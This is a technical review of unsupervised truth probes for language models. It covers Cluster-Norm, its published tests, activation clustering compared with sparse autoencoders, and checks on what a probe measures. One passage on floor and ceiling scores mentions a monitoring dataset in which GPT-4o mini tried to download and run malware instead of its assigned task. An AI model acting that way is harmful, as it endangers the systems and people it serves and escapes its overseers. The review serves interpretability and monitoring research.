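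Laurito and colleagues' main test favours clustering. Their prompts put the random word after the answer, so the activation at the last token comes from the random word itself. The average activations for the two words should therefore differ sharply. A distractor that appears earlier in the text, or is spread across it, may not produce such clear clusters.

Too few clusters can leave a distractor in place. Suppose reviews vary both in the added word and in whether Alice or Bob gives an opinion, which makes four kinds of pair. If k-means forms only two clusters, it will probably split the pairs by whichever feature changes the averages more, and the other feature will still vary within both clusters. With HDBSCAN, the usual sign of this problem is one large cluster with a few small ones around it. The hdbscan documentation recommends leaf clustering in such cases, which selects the smallest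 clusters in the hierarchy instead of the most stable ones.

Having too many clusters is usually less harmful. If HDBSCAN splits the Banana pairs into several groups, each group still contains only "Banana", so centring still removes the word. The cost comes from estimating the means from fewer pairs. Suppose the correct answers are random and equally common. In a cluster of n pairs, centring then leaves on average a fraction 1 − 1/n of the truth variance. For the minimum size of five, this is 80%. The average hides a wide range:

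- With three pairs of one answer and two of the other, 96% remains. The chance of this is 62.5%.
- With four and one, 64% remains. The chance is 31.25%.
- With all five the same, nothing remains. The chance is 6.25%.

Other features that vary at random within the cluster also lose a fifth of their variance on average, so small clusters don't necessarily make truth less prominent relative to those features. But they do weaken the overall signal.

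The number of clusters needed also grows quickly with the number of distractors. Seven independent distractors with two values each produce 128 combinations, so 640 training pairs would give only five pairs per combination. Cluster-Norm is therefore better suited to a few strong distractors than to many weak ones.

The choice between k-means and HDBSCAN depends partly on what the researcher knows. k-means assigns every pair to a cluster, so none are left out as noise, but the researcher has to choose the number of clusters. A researcher who knows that there are two added words can choose two clusters, but could also sort the pairs by word without clustering. HDBSCAN is better suited to an unknown number of distractors, although the minimum cluster size and min_samples still affect how many clusters it finds. With either algorithm, a researcher can read a sample of texts from each cluster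 to see what they share. This requires no labels and could show, for example, that the clusters follow genre.

### Normalising the test data

Laurito and colleagues fit their probes on 70% of each dataset and test them on the rest. They use Cluster-Norm only for the training data and apply whole-dataset normalisation to the test data, because they want a probe to work on new kinds of questions, and a pair from a different dataset may not belong to any cluster found in training. They also think the probe should correspond to a feature of the model's unaltered activations. Normalising the test data as Burns and colleagues do also makes the results easier to compare.

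There is also a practical reason. scikit-learn's HDBSCAN has no function for assigning new points to existing clusters. The separate hdbscan library has one, but according to its documentation, the function uses the clusters found earlier and never forms new ones.

This decision makes the test harder because the distractor is still in the test data. In the worked example, the test differences are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). A probe with weights (0, 1) ignores the first entry and gets all four right. A probe with weights (0.5, 1) would do equally well on the cluster-normalised training data, where the first entry is always zero. On the test data, it gives (3, −1) a score of 0.5 and (−3, 1) a score of −0.5, so it gets both wrong.

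CRC-TPC avoids this problem when the clusters are perfect, because the top component gives no weight to an entry that never varies. CCS may not avoid it, because it starts from random weights, and if an entry is zero in all the training data, changing its weight doesn't affect the loss. The weight therefore stays close to its starting value. This value is likely to be small, since the entries of a random vector of length 1 with 4,096 entries are typically about 0.016 in size, and training can make the useful weights much larger. But the leftover weight differs from run to run, so it could make CCS's accuracy vary somewhat when the distractor is very strong.

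## Whether cluster normalisation works: the published tests

Laurito and colleagues tested Cluster-Norm with the three distractors that Farquhar and colleagues had used: random words, a stated opinion and an implied opinion. Cluster-Norm greatly improved accuracy with random words and gave mixed results with the stated opinion. The implied opinion did not mislead their probes even without Cluster-Norm. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published what appears to be the only independent test so far, and found no appreciable gain.

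Unless stated otherwise, Laurito and colleagues' results below come from layer 24 of Mistral-7B. In each experiment, they fitted 50 probes and used one prompt template per dataset, so differences between templates did not affect the results.

### Random words and a stated opinion

The first two experiments used IMDb film reviews and followed the prompts of Farquhar and colleagues, adding either an unrelated word or Alice's randomly chosen opinion. The table gives accuracy on the review's real sentiment. For CCS, this accuracy is an average over the fitted probes.

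| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS, whole-dataset normalisation | 53% | 56% |
| CCS, Cluster-Norm | 77% | 77% |
| CRC-TPC, whole-dataset normalisation | 51% | 68% |
| CRC-TPC, Cluster-Norm | 81% | 69% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues' test with random words is the clearest evidence that Cluster-Norm can work as intended. Both unsupervised methods performed close to chance without Cluster-Norm, which closed about 60% of the gap to the labelled probe for CCS and about 70% for CRC-TPC. As expected, the paper's plots of the normalised differences show that the first principal component separated the two words after whole-dataset normalisation, but separated favourable from unfavourable reviews after Cluster-Norm.

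The repaired probes were still 13 to 17 points less accurate than the probe trained with labels. Imperfect clusters or the distractor that remained in the test data could explain this gap. The CCS average also doesn't show how a single probe would perform in practice, because a researcher would normally keep the run with the lowest loss.

For sentiment, asking the model directly may work better than probing it. Mistral-7B's own answers were 86% accurate on the ordinary prompts. This figure is not fully comparable with the probe's accuracy on the random-word prompts, because the random word comes after the answer and so cannot appear in a prompt that asks for one. The comparison is fairer when the prompt includes Alice's opinion. In that test, CCS with Cluster-Norm was 77% accurate, compared with 59% for the model's own answers.

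### Why CCS improved and CRC-TPC did not

In the stated-opinion experiment, Cluster-Norm raised the accuracy of CCS by 21 points and of CRC-TPC by one point. Laurito and colleagues attribute the CCS improvement to removing Alice's opinion. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they also report that only a few CCS probes followed her opinion with whole-dataset normalisation. Most were near chance on the real sentiment, so they had apparently found neither the sentiment nor her opinion.

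The result for CRC-TPC supports the same conclusion. CRC-TPC was right 68% of the time before clustering, so its top component cannot have tracked only Alice's random opinion, which would give about 50%. If her opinion did not dominate that component, removing the opinion would have changed the component little. Alternatively, the clusters may not have matched her opinion and so never removed it. In both cases, much of the gain for CCS probably came from something that affects CCS but not CRC-TPC.

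One candidate, which Laurito and colleagues do not test, is the set of features that both members of a pair share. These features cancel in the differences that CRC-TPC uses, but they can raise the loss of CCS, which scores each member separately. In the geometry that Schouten and Bloem describe, CCS can use the direction along which true and false texts differ as its weights if a shared feature is at right angles to that direction. If the angle is oblique, CCS has to tilt its weights away from that direction until the shared feature cancels.

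The table shows four pairs with invented activations, already normalised over the whole dataset. The shared feature adds (3, 3) or (−3, −3) to both members of a pair, and truth adds (1, 0) to the true text and (−1, 0) to the false one.

| Shared feature | Correct answer | Positive member | Negative member | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Positive | (4, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 0) |
| High | Negative | (2, 3) | (4, 3) | (−2, 0) |
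| Low | Positive | (−2, −3) | (−4, −3) | (2, 0) |
| Low | Negative | (−4, −3) | (−2, −3) | (−2, 0) |

CRC-TPC classifies all four pairs correctly from the differences. For CCS, the weights (1, 0) would also give the right answers, but their average loss is about 1.13 because both members of each pair fall on the same side of zero. Training has to find weights such as (1, −1), whose loss is 0.07. Suppose that clustering separates the pairs with a high shared feature from those with a low one. Centring each cluster then turns every activation into (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the weights (1, 0) also reach a loss of 0.07. Cluster-Norm would therefore make the search easier for CCS, but it would do nothing for CRC-TPC because the differences do not change. This is roughly the pattern in the stated-opinion experiment.

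This explanation is a conjecture, but one could test it by subtracting each cluster's shared average from both members of its pairs, which leaves the difference within each pair unchanged. If CCS still improved, the gain could not come from removing a distractor from the differences. The explanation also implies that Cluster-Norm should help CCS somewhat on ordinary prompts without an added distractor.

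### Other models and layers

Laurito and colleagues repeated both experiments on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B. For each model, they took activations from the layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and from the last layer. They present these results mainly as charts.

On prompts with random words, Cluster-Norm usually gave higher accuracy than whole-dataset normalisation. It also tended to help on prompts with Alice's opinion, but the gains were smaller. Averaged over the six models, unsupervised probes tended to do better with Cluster-Norm even on ordinary prompts. This fits the conjecture about shared features, though real reviews may also contain unplanned distractors. Laurito and colleagues describe the gain for CCS as consistent at the last layer and at the layers a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model. They do not mention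 the halfway layer, so the result there may have been less clear.

Mistral-7B is somewhat unusual, because Alice's opinion often misled ordinary CCS probes on the other models. The effect was still weaker than Farquhar and colleagues reported for Chinchilla.

Phi-2 was an exception, because probes three quarters of the way through the model did worse on the stated-opinion experiment with Cluster-Norm than without it. Laurito and colleagues describe only Phi-2 as an outlier and suggest that it may be less capable in general, but the models' own answers give this little support. On the ordinary prompts from that experiment, Phi-2 was 54% accurate, Gemma-7B 51% and Pythia-6.9B 50%. On the ordinary prompts from the random-words experiment, Phi-2 was 84% accurate, compared with 51% for the other two.

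Another possibility is that Phi-2's clusters partly followed the correct answers, but Laurito and colleagues do not report what the clusters contained.

The extra models make it less likely that the gains are specific to Mistral-7B. It is less clear whether the gains would hold on other kinds of data, because all these tests used film reviews and the same two distractors.

### The implied opinion that misled no probes

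In earlier tests on Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies when worked examples in the prompt implied her bias. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this failure on any of the three models they tried.

On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate with ordinary whole-dataset normalisation, including on companies. A few were near chance. A probe that followed Alice would have scored close to 0% on companies, but none did. CRC-TPC was 100% accurate on both companies and other topics when the examples contained Alice's bias. With unbiased examples, it was 100% accurate on companies and 96% on other topics. The first principal component separated "choice 1" from "choice 2" in both cases. With accuracy this high, the experiment cannot show whether Cluster-Norm would help.

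Laurito and colleagues think the difference is most likely due to model size, since Mistral-7B has about 7 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion. They suggest that the smaller model does not represent Alice's bias as cleanly as it represents the correct choice.

The smaller models did pick up the bias, however. The table gives the accuracy of their own answers.

| Model | Companies, unbiased examples | Companies, biased examples | Other topics, unbiased examples | Other topics, biased examples |
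|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

With two choices, 17% is far below chance, so Llama-3-8B must have usually given Alice's answer on companies. The biased examples also made Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B much less accurate on other topics, where Alice was supposed to be right. Size therefore cannot explain the result simply because the pattern doesn't affect small models. Size could still explain it if the pattern affects their output without causing much variance in the activations that the probe uses.

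Besides model size, the two studies also differed in layer depth and training data. The activations came from three quarters of the way through Mistral-7B but from less than halfway through Chinchilla. Running the experiment on several sizes of one model family, at the same relative depth, would separate the effect of size from these other differences.

With biased examples, Mistral-7B answered questions about companies wrongly 61% of the time, but CRC-TPC recovered the correct choice every time without clustering. Researchers wanted unsupervised probes for this kind of situation, so the result is encouraging in that respect.

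### The independent test on mathematics problems

Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-Norm on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained a question and two solutions, exactly one of which was correct, followed by the claim that Response 1 was more correct than Response 2. One prompt in each contrast pair ended by calling this claim true, and the other ended by calling it false. As a distractor, each prompt also included the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by a number that matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

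Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve the accuracy of either CCS or CRC-TPC compared with whole-dataset normalisation. There should have been some room for improvement, because adding the professor's opinion had lowered the accuracy of most methods in the study by more than 10 percentage points. But there was probably less room than with film reviews, since CCS had reached only 67% on GSM8K solutions in Wen and colleagues' tests, which used a different prompt and no distractor.

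This small test covers one model, one dataset and one distractor, and Canavan and colleagues report it in an appendix to a paper about other methods. They did not run Cluster-Norm on their full set of datasets, and they do not state their clustering settings. They conclude only that the result does not meaningfully change their view of how difficult the problem is. The test still provides some evidence because they had no part in developing the method. Its distractor, an expert's opinion about a specific answer, is also more realistic than a stray "banana".

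### Why the two studies may disagree

The experiments with stated opinions are the closest comparison between the two studies, and their results conflict only for CCS. Cluster normalisation improved CCS by 21 points on film reviews but not appreciably on mathematics problems. CRC-TPC gained almost nothing in either experiment.

| | Laurito and colleagues | Canavan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
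| Task | Is the review positive or negative? | Is Response 1 more correct than Response 2? |
| Form of the opinion | "positive" or "negative" | A number that varies with the problem |
| Position of the opinion | After the review, shortly before the answer | Before both solutions |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 21 points higher | No appreciable gain |
| CRC-TPC with Cluster-Norm | 1 point higher | No appreciable gain |

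Neither study shows what caused the difference, so the following explanations are conjecture.

The clusters may not have separated the pairs by the professor's opinion. Alice's opinion is always one of the same two words, which could easily make the averages fall into two groups. The professor gives a different number for each problem, so the pairs can be grouped only by whether that number matches Response 1 or Response 2. The averages would form these two groups only if the model computed which response matched and represented the result strongly and similarly at the last token of every prompt.

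The clusters may also have formed mainly around mathematical content. Problems about prices, ages and distances differ in vocabulary, length and the steps they require. HDBSCAN could have grouped the pairs by these features, leaving the distractor in place, or labelled most pairs as noise. Either outcome would have led to little change, which is what Canavan and colleagues found.

If the clusters had instead reflected which response was really better, accuracy would more likely have fallen than stayed the same. It could still have stayed the same if losing a little information about the better response offset a small gain from removing the distractor.

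The professor's opinion may also have changed the model's own judgement of the solutions. The truth signal would then be weaker, and no normalisation could restore it. A labelled probe on the same activations would help test this explanation. If the probe remained accurate, the correct answer would still be readable from the activations, making the explanation less plausible.

The most informative check would be to skip the clustering algorithm and sort the pairs by which response the professor favoured. The researcher can tell this from the prompts without knowing which response is correct, and could then normalise the two groups separately and fit the probe as usual. If accuracy rose, the problem would be that the algorithm had failed to find the right clusters. If it did not, even perfect clusters would not help with this distractor. Neither paper reports this comparison, the number of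 clusters HDBSCAN found, or the number of pairs it left out.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) has since used a related technique. The paper uses the angles between feature directions to predict where models make errors in combining concepts. Before estimating the directions, it assigns each activation to a background cluster and subtracts that cluster's mean. It does not test Cluster-Norm, since it involves no contrast pairs or unsupervised truth probes. It also leaves automatic discovery of the clusters to future work, which Cluster-Norm needs when nobody knows the distractor in advance.

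## Clustering activations to find concepts not named in advance

Cluster-Norm and two-cluster k-means both start from contrast pairs, so someone has to choose the concept in advance. One can also cluster ordinary activations with no target concept, then read the inputs behind each cluster to see what they share. Researchers mostly do this to learn which distinctions a model makes. It could also reveal distractors that someone fitting an unsupervised probe hadn't thought to check for.

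### The word clusters of BERT

Much of this work follows the procedure in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, where Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered activations from BERT, an early language model with 12 layers. They took 250,000 sentences from news articles and dropped function words such as "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. This left about 210,000 word occurrences. They recorded each occurrence's activation at every layer and clustered each layer's activations separately. Because they clustered occurrences rather than words, the same word can fall into different clusters in different sentences.

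Their algorithm was agglomerative hierarchical clustering with Ward's criterion. Every occurrence starts as its own cluster. At each step, the algorithm merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres. If the two clusters contain a and b points and their centres are a distance d apart, the merger adds:

ab / (a + b) × d²

For four points at 0, 1, 5 and 7 on a line, merging 0 with 1 adds 0.5 and merging 5 with 7 adds 2. Merging the two resulting groups would add 30.25, so it happens last.

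Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters. They chose this number by experiment to avoid many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words. They also tried the elbow and silhouette methods, two standard ways of choosing the number, but found the results unreliable.

Three annotators then looked at 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences their words came from. They judged 243 of the clusters (87.1%) to be meaningful. Their agreement on this question, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

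The definition of "meaningful" was broad enough to include a group of words that all begin with "anti" or all occur at the same position in a sentence. Still, 152 of the 174 labels the annotators used were about meaning, and some of the distinctions were subtle. For example, one cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and the cluster next to it in the hierarchy contained those used for sums of money.

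### Larger models and faster algorithms

Several later papers reuse this procedure. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) applies it to fine-tuned models and matches the clusters to categories people had already defined. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) introduces LACOAT, which uses the clusters to explain individual predictions.

Memory is the main obstacle to using larger datasets, because Ward's method needs the distance between every pair of points. For 200,000 points, that is about 20 billion distances, and Dalvi and colleagues put the memory requirement at about 400 GB. K-means avoids this, but it tends to produce clusters of similar size, while a few words in any language are very common and most are rare. In tests on speech recordings, *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) found that methods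 that build clusters from the bottom up recovered distinct words better than k-means.

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) propose VQLC, a method faster than hierarchical clustering, in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*. VQLC learns a fixed list of vectors, transforms each activation with a small encoder, and assigns the result to the nearest vector. It also trains a decoder to rebuild the original activation from that vector alone. They compared VQLC with hierarchical clustering and k-means on activations from a Qwen model. Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, needed 229 GB of memory for 200,000, and failed on larger sets. For 500,000 tokens, k-means took about 7 minutes and used about 17.5 GB, while VQLC took about 9 minutes and used about 2.5 GB.

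*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) clustered the activations of 100,000 tokens per layer in models of up to 32 billion parameters, using UMAP to reduce the activations to 50 dimensions and then HDBSCAN to cluster them. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) worked at the largest scale, fitting up to 32,000 clusters to 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

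### Clusters compared with directions

A cluster is a region of activation space, and ordinary clustering puts each activation in exactly one cluster. This suits alternatives that exclude each other, such as the days of the week. Clustering can also isolate a group that lies between others. If three groups of activations score about −3, 0 and 3 along some direction, k-means with three clusters separates the middle group from the other two, which no single cut-off along that direction can do.

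A direction gives a graded score, so it can distinguish a mildly favourable review from a very favourable one. Any number of directions can also apply to the same activation. For example, a model might set the first entry of an activation to 4 when the text is in French and the second entry to 3 when the text is about food, with each entry at 0 when its feature is absent.

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
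| English, about sport | (0, 0) |
| French, about sport | (4, 0) |
| English, about food | (0, 3) |
| French, about food | (4, 3) |

Two directions describe all four texts. Clustering needs four groups to do the same, and no group corresponds to "French" or "food" alone. With only two clusters, k-means would separate French from English and lose the food feature, because this split leaves a total squared distance of 9, compared with 16 for separating food from sport.

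Each added two-valued feature can double the number of groups, as with the distractors in Cluster-Norm, so n independent features give up to 2ⁿ groups. Twenty features could produce 1,048,576 groups, about five times the number of word occurrences that Dalvi and colleagues clustered. The number is often much lower because many features rarely occur together. If no text had more than two of the twenty, there would be 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 groups.

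Some clustering methods give each activation partial membership in several clusters, but this doesn't show that the activation represents several concepts at once. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) points out that partial membership in a mixture model expresses uncertainty about which single cluster an activation came from. A membership of one half in "French" and one half in "food" would mean that the text is probably one or the other, not that it is both.

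Truth is probably hard to find by clustering for the same reason. Statements about cats, cities and arithmetic can all be true or false, so truth overlaps with every topic. Unless truth were more prominent in the activations than topic, clustering would at best separate true from false statements within each topic, and a researcher would have to notice that these divisions had something in common.

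The method of Shafran and colleagues, a mixture of factor analysers, combines clusters and directions. It describes an activation x in cluster k as:

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

Here μₖ is the centre of the cluster, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions specific to that cluster, and z is the position along those directions. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues tried to change variables in the model's computation by altering selected parts of this description. The centres alone worked about as well as the full description for an entity's continent, country or language. But accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions when the variable was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. An activation's region therefore captures some information, but other information depends only on where the activation lies within that region.

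### Sparse autoencoders

The main alternative for finding unnamed concepts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. An encoder computes a score for every direction, z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their scores, x̂ = Dz + c, where the columns of D are the directions. Training uses no labels and minimises the squared error between x and x̂, plus a penalty that keeps most scores at zero. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, also describes a version that drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest scores. An SAE could rebuild all four activations in the example about French and food from two directions.

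*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that SAEs generalise k-means. If an SAE could use only one direction at a time, always with a score of 1, it would replace each activation with one of a fixed list of vectors, as k-means does with its cluster centres. An SAE that can use any combination of its d directions has up to 2ᵈ regions, without having to store each combination. The paper also proves that the most accurate method of this general type is a form of clustering with separate principal components in each cluster, similar to the mixture above. Its drawback is that the coordinates in one cluster are unrelated to those in another, whereas an SAE's directions keep their meaning everywhere.

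Adding directions together doesn't always represent a concept well. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the example of "Starbucks", which may need its own direction because it is more than "coffee" plus "star". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that an SAE also cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. The same is true of clustering, since the two features would define the same group.

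### Comparisons on the same models

Three studies from 2026 compare SAEs with clusters or mixtures. Yu and colleagues removed the direction of the concept assigned to a text from the model's final activation, then measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction changed. Shafran and colleagues ran the tests described above, on continents and answer positions. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pushed activations towards a concept such as animals and scored the resulting text from 0 to 2, combining relevance, fluency, instruction-following and variety. Higher numbers are better in all three studies.

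| Study | Model | Test | Clusters or mixture | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B | News topics | 0.444 | 0.338 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B | Film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B | Toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 |
| Shafran and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 85.7% | 71.7% |
| Shafran and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 80.2% | 64.9% |
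| Shafran and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| Shafran and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Answer position | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Appapogu and colleagues | Gemma-3-1B | Average of six concepts | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Appapogu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Days of the week | 0.32 | 1.40 |

Clusters and mixtures score higher than SAEs in most of these comparisons, but the design of the tests explains part of the difference. Yu and colleagues used only the highest-scoring SAE feature for each token, which discards the combination of features that SAEs are designed to provide. Shafran and colleagues fitted their mixture to the benchmark's own training data and took the SAE scores from an earlier paper. They also used labelled examples to select the relevant clusters or features, as did Appapogu and colleagues, so neither study's scores show how easily someone could find a concept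 without labels.

Appapogu and colleagues' results suggest that much of the mixture's advantage on Gemma-3-1B comes from having a centre, which their SAE samples lacked. Sampling around a concept's average activation, without learning any directions, scored 1.39, almost the same as the mixture's 1.40, but did much worse on the other models. On days of the week, the mixture beat the SAE on three models and failed on the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. No method consistently beat asking the model to include the concept.

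The choice of baseline matters in other tests of SAEs too. The 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes a study in which classifiers built on SAE features lost much of their apparent advantage once the researchers compared them with a stronger classifier built on ordinary activations. A fair comparison would use the same data, selection procedure and number of components for both methods.

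### Clustering the directions an SAE has learned

An SAE can also split one concept into many separate directions. This may happen when the concept varies in several dimensions, possibly at the expense of rarer features, according to *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). Clustering the learned directions can group those that belong to the same concept.

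*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures this redundancy. For an SAE trained on Mistral-7B, the paper links any two directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 and treats each connected group as a cluster. For GPT-2, it uses spectral clustering instead. For each cluster of more than three directions, it then counts the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance. The median ratio of directions to components was 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2.

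*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups directions that lie close to the same low-dimensional subspace rather than the same centre. It does this with 512 and 768 clusters and keeps only clusters with at least three dimensions.

Clustering directions avoids the growth in the number of groups described earlier. "French" and "food" remain two directions to cluster no matter how many texts combine them, and a text can still involve directions from several clusters.

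### Checking clusters that nobody named

Clusters often group words by form or position. Dalvi and colleagues compared their 1,000 last-layer clusters with existing categories, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words belonged to the category. About 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech, 23% matched a pattern of capitalisation, and 3.5% consisted of words that begin a sentence. Specht and colleagues had a language model label their clusters and found that 53% of those in Qwen3-8B were purely about syntax, compared with 40% about meaning. In both models they labelled, over 90% of the clusters were better explained by the tokens in them than by the tokens that came next. Such clusters say little about what a model believes, but they could help identify distractors such as punctuation.

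The results also depend on the number of clusters. When Shafran and colleagues raised it from 1,000 to 32,000, more of the Gemma-2-2B clusters centred on a single word or narrow pattern, but most of the Llama 3.1 8B clusters still covered broad themes. There may be no single correct number, since Dalvi and colleagues' annotators judged 142 of 187 combinations of neighbouring clusters (76%) to be meaningful too. If a concept is missing from the clusters, it is therefore worth trying other numbers before concluding that the model doesn't represent it.

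With HDBSCAN, researchers don't have to choose the number of clusters, but in Specht and colleagues' tests it assigned a median of only 45% of tokens to clusters. That share fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones, where the concepts of most interest are likely to be.

A convincing label is weak evidence that a cluster matters to the model. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often labelled clusters more consistently than people did, but consistent labels can still mislead. One of the BERT clusters grouped words such as "Moms" and "Granny" with "Maid" and "housekeeper". It also included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff who uncovered an error. Someone who labelled the cluster "women" would wrongly conclude that the headline was about women.

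SAE labels have similar problems. Shafran and colleagues checked whether the published descriptions of active SAE features fitted the text. Only 29% did, weighted by each feature's contribution to the activation. Their own mixture scored 96%, but they tested part of it differently, by asking annotators whether an activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant members of the cluster lacked. Budd and colleagues cite a more worrying result from Heap and colleagues, who found that SAE features from models with random weights scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained models. A random model is therefore a useful control for clusters too, including the 87% that annotators found meaningful in BERT.

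A stricter test is whether a cluster predicts anything new. Dalvi and colleagues first assigned new words to the cluster with the nearest centre, but this was inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. A logistic regression trained on the labelled clusters reached 75% precision on held-out data. The classifier can therefore often identify a word's cluster, but this doesn't show that the language model uses the cluster.

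Yu and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses a concept, by removing the concept and measuring the effect on the output. The result can disagree with how judges rank the concepts. On news topics with Llama 2 7B, three language models acting as judges ranked the k-means concepts as the best match for the model's output, with an average rank of 1.2, compared with 1.9 for hierarchical clustering and 2.1 for VQLC. But removing the k-means concepts changed the model's confidence by only 0.010, less than half the change from removing the concepts found by either of the other methods. The judges agreed with each other less in this case than in the others, and all three effects were small.

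## Checking what a recovered direction measures

Probes, like clusters, can look convincing for the wrong reasons. Researchers can narrow down what a probe measures with a series of checks, starting with easy ones that need only the recorded activations and ending with ones that change the model's computation.

### Floor, ceiling and spread

An accuracy of 75% means little without the scores of a random probe (the floor) and a labelled probe (the ceiling) on the same activations. With both, one can express a result as a share of the gap:

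(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a probe at 75% is halfway between them. When the ceiling is low, a linear probe cannot recover the answer at that layer, so an unsupervised probe's failure there is not evidence against its training objective. If the ceiling is high and the unsupervised probe is near the floor, the probe failed to find an answer that a linear probe can recover.

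The ceiling can mislead when something other than truth separates the labelled groups. Canavan and colleagues took their command sequences from recordings of GPT-4o mini either doing its assigned task honestly or trying to download and run malware. A weaker model had written at least one of the ten commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. Without recognising any malware, a probe that detected only the weaker model's commands would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one 58% of the time and tie otherwise, for an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79.

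The next check is to refit the probe from different random starts. This needs no labels, because it compares the runs' answers with each other. The sign of the direction is arbitrary, so agreement on 5% of questions is as good as agreement on 95%. If two runs agree on about 50%, they have probably found different features, as some CCS runs did on Chinchilla.

Agreement between repeated runs shows only that the data favour one feature. CRC-TPC has no random starts, so it gives the same line every time, even when that line separates "Banana" from "Shed". Refitting such a method on different random halves of the data shows whether the result depends on a few unusual pairs.

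### Accuracy against suspected distractors

To test for a distractor, researchers can label each question by a property, such as its length, its topic or an opinion in the prompt, and measure how well the probe's answers match that label. The property is usually clear from the text, so the test doesn't require the correct answers.

A probe's accuracy on truth limits its accuracy on a distractor, and vice versa. If truth and the distractor are unrelated and each splits the questions in half, they agree on half of the questions. The probe is right about both or neither where they agree, and about exactly one where they differ, so the two accuracies add up to at most 150%. A probe that matches Alice's opinion 90% of the time can be right about the sentiment at most 60% of the time, and one that is 95% accurate on truth can match any such distractor at most 55% of the time.

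High accuracy rules out that a probe is following a distractor unrelated to truth in the test data, even one nobody has thought of. But a probe can also be accurate by following a property that usually coincides with the correct answer. Checking for this requires separately scoring the questions where the two disagree. A probe with 98% accuracy where they agree and 30% where they disagree is mostly following the distractor, even if disagreements are so rare that its overall accuracy is 95%.

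### Transfer to other datasets

A property that coincides with truth in one dataset may not do so in another. Burns and colleagues fitted CCS on each of their ten datasets and tested it on every other. The probes fitted on Amazon reviews transferred well, with an average accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 71.5% for a single probe fitted on all the datasets. Burns and colleagues suggest that the Amazon probes transferred well because correct and incorrect answers may differ more sharply in the activations on easy tasks.

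This makes it unlikely that the probes merely learned which answer word was more often correct, because the words changed from "positive" and "negative" to "yes" and "no". However, Burns and colleagues generally reported accuracy under the better of the two possible signs for each test set. If they did so here, a probe that was right on 80% of reviews and 20% of news topics would appear to score 80% on both. A stricter test would choose the sign on the first dataset and keep it for the others.

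Features other than truth, such as what an educated person would answer, can also transfer. Failure to transfer is hard to interpret too, because the direction a model uses for truth may change with the prompt.

### Consistency under reversed wording

A probe for truth should change its answer when a statement is reversed. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* introduces a test of this called Polarity-Aware CCS. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal pair a safe statement with a harmful one that contradicts it, and make two versions of each, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". An ordinary CCS probe then gives four probabilities: s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one.

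Agreeing with the safe statement should be about as probable as rejecting the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺. Polar Consistency (PC) measures the mismatch:

PC = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

The sign terms make PC negative if the probe favours one statement when the answer is "Yes" but the other when the answer is "No". The Contradiction Index (CI) is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

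CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

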